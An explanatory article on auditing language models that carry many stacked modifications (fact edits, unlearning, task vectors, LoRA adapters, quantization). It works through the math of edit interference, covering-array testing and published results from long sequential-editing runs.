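# Auditing a model that has received many targeted modifications

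## Targeted modifications and how they accumulate in one model

A targeted modification is a developer's change to a trained AI model that is meant to alter one specific property, such as a single fact or the model's size in memory, and leave the rest alone. Companies that run large language models (programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment) make such changes routinely. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) mentions adaptation to new subject areas, corrected facts, new policies and, increasingly, training on the traffic a model receives in service. Researchers have mostly studied the various kinds of change separately, as *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) points out, and each kind has its own tests. The model that answers users carries all the changes at once, so auditing it means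 checking the whole set.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model calculates its output from its input using numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights, arranged in matrices. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by some of these matrices and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text in its training data. The first and most expensive round, pretraining, uses a huge, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

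In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the fine-tuned weights as Φ0 + ΔΦ, the pretrained weights plus a change. In full fine-tuning, ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model, or 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3.

A model's weights aren't labeled, so a developer cannot look up the row for "capital of France" and retype it. Every modification of the weights instead relies on an algorithm to work out which numbers to change, and by how much, to get the desired change in output. Because the same numbers also affect other outputs, a modification can have side effects.

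### The kinds of modification

Kolbeinsson and colleagues call a targeted update after pretraining an "intervention" and divide it into four parts: an operation that produces the new model, settings that control the operation's strength, a loss (the quantity the operation is meant to reduce) and a criterion of success. The criterion deserves an auditor's closest attention because it differs between kinds of modification.

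An *edit* changes what a model outputs about a particular fact. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, basketball), and an edit request names a new object, such as baseball. Their method, MEMIT, edits a short run of layers. It treats a weight matrix in each layer as a memory that returns a value for every key, where the key encodes the subject. MEMIT computes the values that would lead the model to the new objects and measures the gap between those values and what the current weights return. It then solves a least-squares problem for a weight change that closes this gap while disturbing older associations as little as possible. Meng and colleagues judge the edited model by whether it gives the new answer (efficacy), gives it when the question is reworded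 (generalization), keeps its answers about similar subjects such as Kobe Bryant unchanged (specificity), and still writes normal sentences (fluency).

A *removal*, which most of the literature calls unlearning, is an attempt to make a model lose particular knowledge or the influence of particular data. In the strict sense, a removal succeeds if the new model is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch on the training set D without a subset F, called the "forget set". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this strict sense. Many methods called unlearning instead lower the probability of certain sentences, scramble the internal signals that certain questions produce, or train the model to refuse.

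Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. After the developer "removes" the data, the model no longer answers the questions in that dataset, but the data still influences it, because it solves hard problems that a model retrained without the data could not. Before testing, an auditor therefore has to establish whether the developer promised to stop the model from answering those questions or to remove the data's influence.

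A *task vector* is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base model, τ = θft − θpre. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add it to any model of the same architecture, with a scaling factor λ that they choose on held-out data:

θnew = θ + λτ

Subtracting the vector pushes the model in the opposite direction. For instance, to make a model less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tune a copy on toxic comments and subtract the resulting vector from the original. Adding several vectors together is one form of model merging, which directly combines the weights of separately trained networks and is the subject of Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026).

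A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) *adapter* is a small set of trained weights that a developer attaches to a model. Hu and colleagues freeze a weight matrix W0 and train only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W0. The layer then computes with W0 + BA. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together hold about 98,000. The developer can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another while the model is running, or merge it by storing the sum W0 + BA. Subtracting BA from the merged matrix recovers W0 if nobody has changed the matrix since the merge.

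*Compression* makes a model cheaper to run. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, and quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and need at least two 80-gigabyte processors, whereas at 4 bits they take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one. Compression is not meant to change the model's behaviour, but quantization changes nearly every weight, and the original weights cannot be recovered from the rounded ones alone.

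Developers also apply *patches outside the weights*. They can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before every conversation), filter inputs or outputs, or connect the model to a memory or to tools such as a search engine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, reserve the term "agent" for models with additions like memory and tools. A filter can stop a model from disclosing something, but the weights still contain it, as Yoon and colleagues stress. Such patches are also hard to see from outside. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, uses "version drift" for cases where a provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes its filters, default settings or infrastructure, and nothing in the response reveals the change.

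### Why the changes pile up

Instead of modifying an existing model, a developer could train a new one that has all the wanted properties from the start. Retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive, as Meng and colleagues note, and correcting a wrong product name does not justify the cost. Even full fine-tuning becomes expensive when a company needs many variants. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would occupy about 35 terabytes, against 354 gigabytes for one copy with a hundred adapters. A retrained model also differs from its predecessor everywhere, so the developer has to test it from scratch.

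Reasons to modify a model keep arising at different times. Facts go out of date. People invoke privacy law to have their data deleted, authors sue over copyright (Yoon and colleagues cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*), and business customers have their own data rules. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also list new regulations and shrinking computing budgets. A safety team finds a harmful request that the model should have refused. The developer normally applies each new change to the deployed model, which still carries the effects of earlier changes.

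The modifications in one model may come from more than one party. Apple (2025) describes an on-device model of about three billion weights that uses 2-bit quantization-aware training, which accounts for the later rounding during training. The same release lets app developers train LoRA adapters. A running model can therefore combine Apple's compression with an outside developer's adapter, though neither party controls both.

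### Composition in sequence and by addition

Composition is the application of two or more modifications to one model, and it takes two forms.

In sequence, the developer computes each change on the model that already contains the earlier ones. If θ0 stands for the original weights and Δt(θ) for the change that the t-th modification produces when it starts from weights θ, then

θ1 = θ0 + Δ1(θ0), θ2 = θ1 + Δ2(θ1), and so on.

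By addition, the developer computes every change separately on the same base and sums them, usually with scaling factors:

θT = θ0 + λ1Δ1(θ0) + λ2Δ2(θ0) + … + λTΔT(θ0).

MEMIT computes its weight change from the difference between the target values and the values the current weights return. If another modification has already altered those weights, the same edit request leads to a different weight change. In principle, a later change in a sequence can therefore take account of an earlier one, but the result may depend on the order. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call this order sensitivity and have a measure for it. Adding up separately computed weight changes gives the same result in any order, but each change is computed without the others present.

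A developer can also undo a change more easily in a sum than in a sequence. In a sum, subtracting λ2Δ2(θ0) leaves exactly the model that would have existed without the second modification. In a sequence, the same subtraction generally leaves a different model, because the third and fourth changes started from weights that included the second.

Real histories mix the two, and the installation date does not determine which one applies. If a developer trains an adapter on the original base and later merges it into a model that has since been edited, the adapter arrives last but was trained without the edits, so this is composition by addition. Batches of edits need similar care because a later batch can contradict an earlier one. MEMIT solves for all the facts in a batch together, and Meng and colleagues exclude lists that give one subject and relation two different objects, but that rule only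 covers conflicts within a single list.

### An invented model with five changes

Usama and Qadir write a model's update history as f0 → f1 → … → fT, where f0 is the original model, ft is the model after the t-th update, and T is the number of updates so far. At each step, the incumbent is the model in service, and the candidate is the modified model that may replace it.

In this hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain runs a customer assistant on a publicly available model, f0, and modifies the model five times in a year.

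| Model | Change | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 300 fact edits with new product names and pack sizes | Questions about the 300 products, in several wordings, and about similar products |
| f2 | Removal of a drug handbook after its licence ran out | Questions about passages from the handbook |
| f3 | Adapter for insurance questions, which a supplier trained on f0; the chain merges it into f2 | Accuracy on insurance questions |
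| f4 | Refusal fix: fine-tuning so that the assistant declines to give children's doses and refers parents to a pharmacist | Requests for children's doses |
| f5 | Compression from 16 to 4 bits | Score on a general benchmark |

Every candidate passed its test and became the incumbent, but the benchmark was the only test anyone ran on f5, the model customers now use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and its score is the share that a model gets right. Say f4 and f5 both answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The compressed model, f5, may still get 60 questions wrong that f4 got right, and 60 right that f4 got wrong. On 40 more, it may have replaced one wrong answer with another. The two models would then differ on 160 answers despite having the same score. Usama and Qadir make the general point that accuracy tests do not show where such changes occur if gains and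 losses cancel out. It matters greatly to the pharmacy whether the 60 newly wrong answers are about film history or drug interactions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audits it proposes combine evaluation, which measures what a system does, with verification, which confirms or refutes a specific claim about it. A benchmark score is an evaluation, while verifying the claim that the handbook is gone from the model requires the test designed for that removal and a record of what the chain of modifications did. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to run several kinds of check, since a model can pass one and fail another.

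An audit result can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings remain valid, and they want major changes to trigger a new review. A finding about f4 is evidence about f5 only if there is a reason to think it carries over.

Three questions face an auditor of f5: does each earlier change still hold, what else changed, and which change caused it?

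The auditor can check whether the earlier changes still hold by rerunning the tests for f1 to f4 on f5, if those tests were kept. This is simple enough for the product names. It is harder for the handbook if removal in the strict sense was promised, because the proper comparison is with a model trained without the handbook and then given the other four changes, and almost certainly nobody has built one.

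To find unintended changes, the auditor has to test inputs that no update was meant to affect, such as questions about opening hours or first aid. The auditor can give two models the same inputs and count how often their decisions differ, which requires no answer key. Comparing f5 with f4 isolates the effect of the compression, while comparing f5 with f0 captures the whole year's changes, including small shifts that went unnoticed at every step. To exclude intended changes from the count, the auditor needs a record, made beforehand, of where each update was supposed to act.

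Finding the cause is the most laborious part. Suppose f4 gives a product's new name but f5 gives the old one. Compression may have caused this by itself, or the adapter may already have weakened the edit without changing the answer, so that rounding was then enough to change it. To separate the two explanations, the auditor could compress f2, which has the edits but not the adapter, and ask for the name again. This is possible only if f2 was saved. If the compressed f2 gives the new name, rounding the edited model was not enough by itself to bring back the old one. The likelier explanation is then interference from a later change, meaning that one modification's effect has changed because another is present. Five modifications allow 26 combinations of two or more, even ignoring order, so an auditor can build and test only some of them.

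## Theory: why modifications that work alone can interfere

Two modifications of one model can interfere because they act through the same weights. For fact edits, a short, exact formula gives the size of the interference, and a weight matrix with two numbers is enough to illustrate it. Fine-tuning has no exact formula, but an approximation for small steps explains why the order of training matters.

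### The rank-one edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the predecessor of MEMIT, changes a single weight matrix, W, to change one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as the same kind of memory as in MEMIT, where the key k returns the value Wk. Keys and values are vectors, or lists of numbers. The stored keys are the columns of the matrix K, and their values are the columns of V.

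To edit a fact, ROME first computes a key k\* for the fact's subject. Meng and colleagues run the model on texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different random opening, and average the layer's activations at the name's last token to get k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model likely to name the new object when v\* replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the search objective keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.

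The edited matrix Ŵ has to return v\* for k\* exactly and otherwise fit the stored pairs as well as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Write C = KKᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. C records how strongly the stored keys point in each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimate it once from Wikipedia text. If W already fits the stored pairs as well as possible, then WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and setting the derivative to zero gives

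ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore, if C has an inverse,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank one" means. Putting this Ŵ into the constraint determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The numerator is the gap between the value the developer wants and the value W returns now. The same formula also gives the side effect on any other key k:

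Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The side effect is the gap multiplied by the overlap between the two keys, so it is zero only if there was no gap to close or the keys do not overlap. The factor C⁻¹ suppresses the change in directions where many stored keys lie and amplifies it where few do (*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, 2026). This keeps the total disturbance as small as the constraint allows, but an individual stored fact can still change.

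Because the key depends on the subject and not the relation, two edits about the same product, such as its pack size and its manufacturer, have practically the same key, with an overlap of 1. The second edit replaces the value the first one wrote, so the first fact survives only if the new value also encodes it.

### Two edits with overlapping keys

Suppose that C is the identity matrix, so that the stored keys are spread evenly over all directions, and that the layer returns one number instead of a vector. W starts as (0, 0). The keys are k1 = (1, 0) and k2 = (0.6, 0.8), and the developer wants the layer to return 1 for both. Both keys have length 1, so their overlap is their dot product, 0.6.

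The first edit closes a gap of 1 by adding 1 × k1, which gives W = (1, 0). This matrix returns 0.6 for k2, so the second edit closes the remaining gap of 0.4 by adding 0.4 × k2 = (0.24, 0.32). This gives W = (1.24, 0.32), which returns 1 for k2 but 1.24 for k1.

| Procedure | Final W | Value for k1 | Value for k2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit k1, then k2 | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |
| Edit k2, then k1 | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 1.24 |
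| Compute each edit on the original W and add them | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Solve for both together | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

Applying the edits in sequence makes the last one exact but leaves the earlier one off by the gap closed by the second edit, multiplied by the overlap (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). Computing the edits separately and adding them distorts both. Solving for them jointly satisfies both requests, so the matrix can hold both edits.

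An error of 0.24 may not change an answer, but the error is larger if the two edits pull in opposite directions. With a target of −1 for k2, the second gap is −1.6, and the sequence ends at W = (0.04, −1.28). The value for k1 drops from 1 to 0.04, so the second edit has almost erased the first. The joint solution (1, −2) still satisfies both edits, but it is twice as long as (1, 0.5), and a larger change in the weights disturbs more of what the matrix already stores. If two requests have the same key and different targets, no matrix can satisfy both.

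Repeating the edits also helps in this example. Editing k1 again after k2 restores k1's value to 1 and leaves k2 off by 0.144. Each further repetition multiplies the remaining error by the overlap, 0.6. With an overlap near 1, removing most of the error would take very many repetitions.

The second edit harms the first because C was estimated before any editing and so does not include the first edit's keys. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) compares the ordinary formula with a "history-aware" one that adds the keys of all earlier edits to the protected set. It proves that the history-aware version ends with a smaller total weight change, provided the edits do not pull the weights in opposing directions. A developer can use this version only if the earlier keys were kept or can be recomputed.

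A later modification can also break an edit without changing the edited matrix. Earlier layers compute the key, so if fine-tuning or an adapter changes those layers, the same subject may produce a different key. Suppose W = (1, 0) after the first edit, and a change to an earlier layer turns k1 into (0.8, 0.6). The lookup now returns 0.8. Comparing W before and after the update would not reveal the problem, because W is the same.

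Some failures in a run of edits have causes other than overlapping keys. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that models could collapse suddenly after a single edit because ROME's published code used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key of the bare prompt in others.

### Protecting keys with a projection

The formula suggests a stricter form of protection, which is to allow only weight changes that leave the values of chosen keys unchanged. If K0 holds those keys, a change Δ meets this condition when ΔK0 = 0. Such a Δ lies in the (left) null space of K0.

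Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, build K0 from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. They split K0K0ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the stored keys lies along it, and discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01. From the remaining directions they form a projection matrix P, which removes the discarded part of any change. The method applies ΔP instead of Δ. If PK0 = 0, then

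(W + ΔP)K0 = WK0

and the preserved facts keep their values however large the edit is.

In the two-edit example, protecting k1 = (1, 0) means freezing the first weight. The second edit can then change only the second weight, which must increase by 0.5 to raise the value for k2 from 0.6 to 1. The result is (1, 0.5), the same as the joint solution, even though the edits were made one after the other.

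Protecting earlier edits shrinks the free space available to later ones. Once k1 and k2 are both protected, no permitted edit can change a two-number matrix, so a third key (0, 1) will always return 0.5. A larger matrix has more directions, but they run out in the same way. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extends the projection to earlier edits by subtracting the directions of each new batch from P. Fang and colleagues leave P fixed and only penalize changes to earlier edits, so their guarantee covers the original facts but not the edits.

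An edit may need a large weight change even when free space remains. If a new key overlaps heavily with protected ones, only a small part of it lies in the free space, and the change there must be large to close the gap. With an overlap of 0.995, the free part of a key of length 1 is about 0.1 long, so the weight change has to be ten times the gap. The same limit appears in continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another. Projection confines each task to a smaller space than the last, and according to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), it works poorly or fails when the tasks' inputs overlap substantially. *TRGP* (2022) includes a toy case in which projection removes the whole training signal for the second task, so the network does not learn it.

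The guarantee also depends on a null space that real models hardly have. Liu and colleagues point out that K0K0ᵀ typically has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so any nonzero change to the weights alters the output for at least one stored key. AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below a threshold as zero, so every edit slightly disturbs the preserved facts. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, they found that this disturbance kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which uses no projection.

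*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the projection matrix is almost equal to the identity, because only a few dozen directions exceed the default threshold. Switching the projection off made little difference to the success of edits or to their side effects. Most of the stability came from the penalty on the size of each change. Lowering the threshold to protect more directions improved answers about other subjects, but edits succeeded much less often. The two findings are consistent because the default projection blocks the few directions that the stored keys use most, while the keys also have small components in many others.

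An auditor should therefore not accept "we used null-space editing" as proof that earlier knowledge is intact. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the guarantee assumes the method has found the right key for each subject and holds only for the sample of facts in K0. In their runs, performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

### Gradient steps in either order

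Fine-tuning consists of many gradient steps. For a dataset A, let L_A be the loss, g_A its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and H_A its Hessian, the matrix describing how the gradient changes as the weights move. One step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_A(θ).

Starting from θ0, a step on A followed by a step on B gives

θ_AB = θ0 − ηg_A − ηg_B(θ0 − ηg_A)

The second gradient comes from weights that the first step has already moved. To first order, it equals g_B − ηH_B g_A, with everything now measured at θ0. Substituting this gives

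θ_AB ≈ θ0 − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

For the reverse order, the last term is η²H_A g_B. The terms in η are identical, so the steps commute to first order, and the difference appears in the second:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this with an error term of order η³ for sufficiently smooth losses. The expression in parentheses is a Lie bracket, which measures how far two movements fail to commute. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compares this to walking on a sphere, where going east then north leads to a different place than going north then east.

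A model with a single weight θ shows how a tiny effect of training order grows with more steps. Let dataset A pull the weight towards 1 and dataset B towards −1, with L_A = ½(θ − 1)² and L_B = ½(θ + 1)², and start from θ0 = 0 with learning rate η = 0.1. One step on A followed by one on B ends at −0.01, and the reverse order ends at 0.01. The difference, −0.02, exactly matches the formula. With 20 steps on each dataset, the end points are about −0.77 and 0.77, so the last dataset nearly determines the result.

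The conflict is likely to be larger when the data changes sharply between tasks, according to *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis* (2023). But a difference in the weights may not affect a particular behaviour. Let L_E be the loss on a third set of inputs, such as the test of an earlier modification, and let g_E be its gradient. Sweeney shows that the order changes L_E by about η² times the dot product of g_E and the bracket. When g_E and the bracket are perpendicular, the order has almost no effect on L_E.

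Sweeney used the sign of this product to predict which of two orders would give the lower loss on a target dataset. With one step per dataset, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time for instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) and 98.9% for training on human preferences. With 20 steps, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these experiments trained only 1–2% of the weights. The formula explains why order matters, but for a full fine-tuning run an auditor should compare the actual models.

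### When task vectors add cleanly

Adding task vectors gives the same result in any order. If each vector came from a single gradient step, the merged parameters would be θ0 − η(g_A + g_B), the part that both orders of sequential training share. Real task vectors come from many steps, but Crisostomi shows that they still behave approximately like gradients under standard assumptions. Addition can still fail because each vector may change the model's outputs on the other task's inputs.

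Clean addition would mean the following. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x with weights θ, and let τ1 and τ2 be task vectors for two tasks with different inputs. Then

- f(x; θ0 + τ1 + τ2) = f(x; θ0 + τ1) on inputs of task 1,
- f(x; θ0 + τ1 + τ2) = f(x; θ0 + τ2) on inputs of task 2,
- f(x; θ0 + τ1 + τ2) = f(x; θ0) on all other inputs.

In 2023 Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues traced this behaviour to a property they named weight disentanglement. In a model with this property, the output is a sum of parts, one for each task vector, and each part is zero outside its own task's inputs. A developer cannot establish the property from the weights alone, because it is defined by the model's outputs on particular inputs.

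Two task vectors can interfere even when they are orthogonal, so the angle between them doesn't show whether they will. For a small change τ, the output on x shifts by about τ · ∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Let τ1 = (1, 0), τ2 = (0, 1) and ∇f(x) = (1, 1) for an input of task 1. The vectors are orthogonal, yet τ2 shifts this output as much as τ1 does. To leave task 1 unaffected, τ2 must be orthogonal to ∇f(x) on that task's inputs, whatever its angle to τ1.

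Task vectors can also interfere because their lengths differ. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, found that a tenfold higher learning rate made task vectors five to seven times longer. If two orthogonal vectors differ in length by a factor of five, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the long one and 0.20 with the short one (1 would mean the same direction). *DisTaC* concludes that the merged model mimics the long vector's task and loses the other. In the small-change approximation, however, the short vector still contributes what it did alone, so the harm has to come from the long vector's effect on inputs from the short vector's task, which orthogonality does not prevent.

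The approximation itself becomes inaccurate for larger changes, because the layers of a network multiply each other's effects. For example, a toy network with two layers of one weight each computes f(x) = w2 × w1 × x. If both weights start at 0, setting either one to 1 leaves every output at 0, but setting both to 1 makes the output x. The two changes are orthogonal, but no test of either one alone could reveal their combined effect.

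### How many combinations there are to test

If a three-layer model, f(x) = w3 × w2 × w1 × x, starts with all its weights at zero, the output changes only when all three weights change, so even testing every pair of modifications finds nothing.

The number of combinations an auditor has to consider depends on how the model is used. If a developer can switch 20 changes on and off independently, as with separate adapters, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty subsets. At one hour per subset, testing them all on one machine would take about 120 years. If the changes could also be made in any order, the full set alone would have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. A fixed sequence of 20 changes produces only 20 modified states, and users never encounter any other combination. The auditor can test all 20 states and needs to test other combinations only to find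 the cause of a failure.

When changes can be switched on and off, software testers use covering arrays. A covering array of strength 2 is a list of configurations in which every pair of changes appears at least once in each of its four states: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. Three changes need four configurations.

| Configuration | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
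| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | on |

Eight configurations are enough to test every pair among 20 changes, because each configuration tests many pairs at once. Eighteen are enough for strength 3, which covers all eight on/off combinations of every three changes.

If every configuration in a strength-2 array passes, the auditor can rule out any failure that occurs whenever two particular changes are in a particular combination of states, provided the test inputs would reveal it. The array can miss failures that require three changes. In the table, the three-layer network passes all four configurations and fails only when A, B and C are all on. Pairwise testing can also miss a conflict between two changes if a third change masks it in every tested configuration that includes both. The array covers different orders or scaling factors only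 if the auditor includes them as variables.

Failures from gradual accumulation are particularly hard to find this way. Suppose each of 20 changes moves a score by 0.04 towards a threshold 0.5 away. Crossing it takes at least 13 changes, so arrays of strength 2 or 3 aren't guaranteed to find the failure. The auditor needs to test the model with all 20 changes on or bound the total drift.

When a configuration fails, the auditor also doesn't know which changes caused the failure. With ten changes on, any of 45 pairs could be responsible, and the auditor has to switch changes off one at a time to narrow them down.

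## Experiments with long runs of edits and removals

The simplest combination of modifications to study is one kind repeated many times on the same model. Every step uses the same method and the same test, so if later steps have worse results than earlier ones, the accumulated changes are the likely cause. Published runs include 20,000 fact edits and 300 removal requests, each on a single model.

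### Sequential edits with ROME and MEMIT

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited two models that are small by current standards, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edits came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false statements, such as the claim that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. False statements make the test harder because each edit has to override what the model has already learned. They drew four random samples of 1,000 statements and applied each sample with ROME, one statement at a time. No subject appeared twice, so no edit contradicted an earlier one.

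An edit counted as successful if the model then gave the new object a higher probability than the old one. About every ten edits, the researchers also rechecked the earlier edits and ran four language tasks of 200 examples each, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, got worse at the four language tasks and made more mistakes about neighbouring subjects. Then a single edit erased nearly all the earlier ones. From that point the model failed the language tasks, and new edits began to fail too. Gupta and colleagues call these two phases gradual and catastrophic forgetting. The catastrophic phase began after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the run.

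To find out whether ROME's sudden collapse came from the accumulated edits or the last one, the researchers made the last edit alone on an unmodified model. That model broke too. Such edits, called disabling edits, moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. Interference between edits therefore did not cause the sudden collapse, although it did cause the gradual loss that came first.

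In a run of 2,000 single edits on GPT-J, MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, and the model began to break down after roughly 1,400 edits. When the researchers moved the edit that triggered the breakdown to the front of the sequence, it no longer broke the model, so MEMIT's collapse did depend on the edits that came before.

In a follow-up, Gupta and colleagues traced ROME's disabling edits to the coding error described above, which mixed two versions of a subject's key. The update formula suggests why this could do so much damage. ROME divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which is always positive when both keys are the same. If they differ, the product can be close to zero, which makes the weight change very large. The corrected version, r-ROME, made 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits to GPT-J without causing a collapse. The table compares it with the original code, and with r-ROME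 when every edit starts from a fresh copy of the model.

| Share of successes | r-ROME, 5,000 separate edits | Original ROME, 5,000 in sequence | r-ROME, 5,000 in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 99.7% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Edited fact, reworded | 99.1% | 59.1% | 96.2% |
| Neighbouring facts unchanged | 80.6% | 52.1% | 59.5% |

The model retained the edits but retained neighbouring facts much less well. The test checks which of two objects the model gives the higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%. The correct object's average lead fell from 26 percentage points when edits were made separately to 0.2 points when they were made in sequence. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines over long runs, which they regard as a limitation of ROME that better code does not fix.

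### Editors built for long runs

By 2025, researchers were testing longer sequences of edits on newer models. *MEMOIR* (2025) introduces an editor of the same name, designed to overwrite as little stored information as possible. The paper compares it with older methods on Meta's LLaMA-3, using edits from ZsRE, a set of true facts written as questions and answers. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 after 7,000 and 15,000 edits.

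| Editor | Edited facts | Edited facts, reworded | Other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00 / not tested | 0.00 / not tested | 0.00 / not tested |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

AlphaEdit's near-total failure is consistent with Suresh and Hariharan's replication, in which performance declined after about 5,000 edits. GRACE keeps its edits in a separate lookup table and leaves the original weights alone, so it can accumulate edits without damaging other facts, but it usually fails to apply an edit when the question is reworded. MEMOIR does much better on reworded questions, and its scores fall only moderately when the number of edits doubles.

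Other recent editors do change the model's own weights and still work after many edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20,000 edits in 200 batches. Both editors use a step that the researchers call lifelong normalization, and performance collapsed immediately when they removed it.

For each edit, these methods take the input vector of the layer they are changing and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which indicates how the output has to change. Lifelong normalization standardizes each component of both vectors by subtracting its running average over all edits so far and dividing by its running standard deviation. The methods then calculate a weight change from the normalized vectors by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large changes.

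Suppose one gradient component is always near 5 and varies by about 0.1, so that two edits have the values 5.1 and 4.9. Without normalization, both edits push the weights almost equally hard in the same direction. Normalization changes the values to 1 and −1, which removes the shared direction that makes edits interfere and keeps the differences between them.

Ma and colleagues also used the method to apply the second half of an edit sequence to two models, one that had already received the first half and one that had not. Surprisingly, the edits worked better on the model that had already been edited. They attribute this to the earlier edits supplying data for estimating the averages and standard deviations, which makes the normalization more accurate. Their own editor, StableEdit, uses this effect by making some practice edits before the real sequence begins. The running statistics are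 therefore part of the modified model's state and belong in its modification record, since a developer who continues editing without them has to start estimating again.

Ma and colleagues also prove that, with this kind of normalization, successive weight changes become nearly orthogonal and stay limited in size. The proof assumes that all edits are drawn independently from one distribution, which would be false for a company that edits product names for a year and then turns to drug warnings. It also assumes that the gradient statistics stabilize as edits accumulate. This cannot be checked directly, although the running estimates did stabilize in their experiments. Orthogonal weight changes can still affect each other's outputs, as with task vectors, so the proof does not replace testing the edited model.

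*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) examines general ability more closely. Its editing method, RLSEdit, penalizes departures from the original weights and from a reference mapping, and the computation needed for a new edit does not grow with the number of earlier ones. After up to 10,000 edits to Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, it preserved language understanding, knowledge, mathematics and coding better than existing methods. The models had 7 to 8 billion weights, and the method has not yet been tested on larger ones.

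### What edit-success scores leave out

The efficacy score only measures whether the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. If the new object has a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, the edit counts as a success, though the model will almost always write something else.

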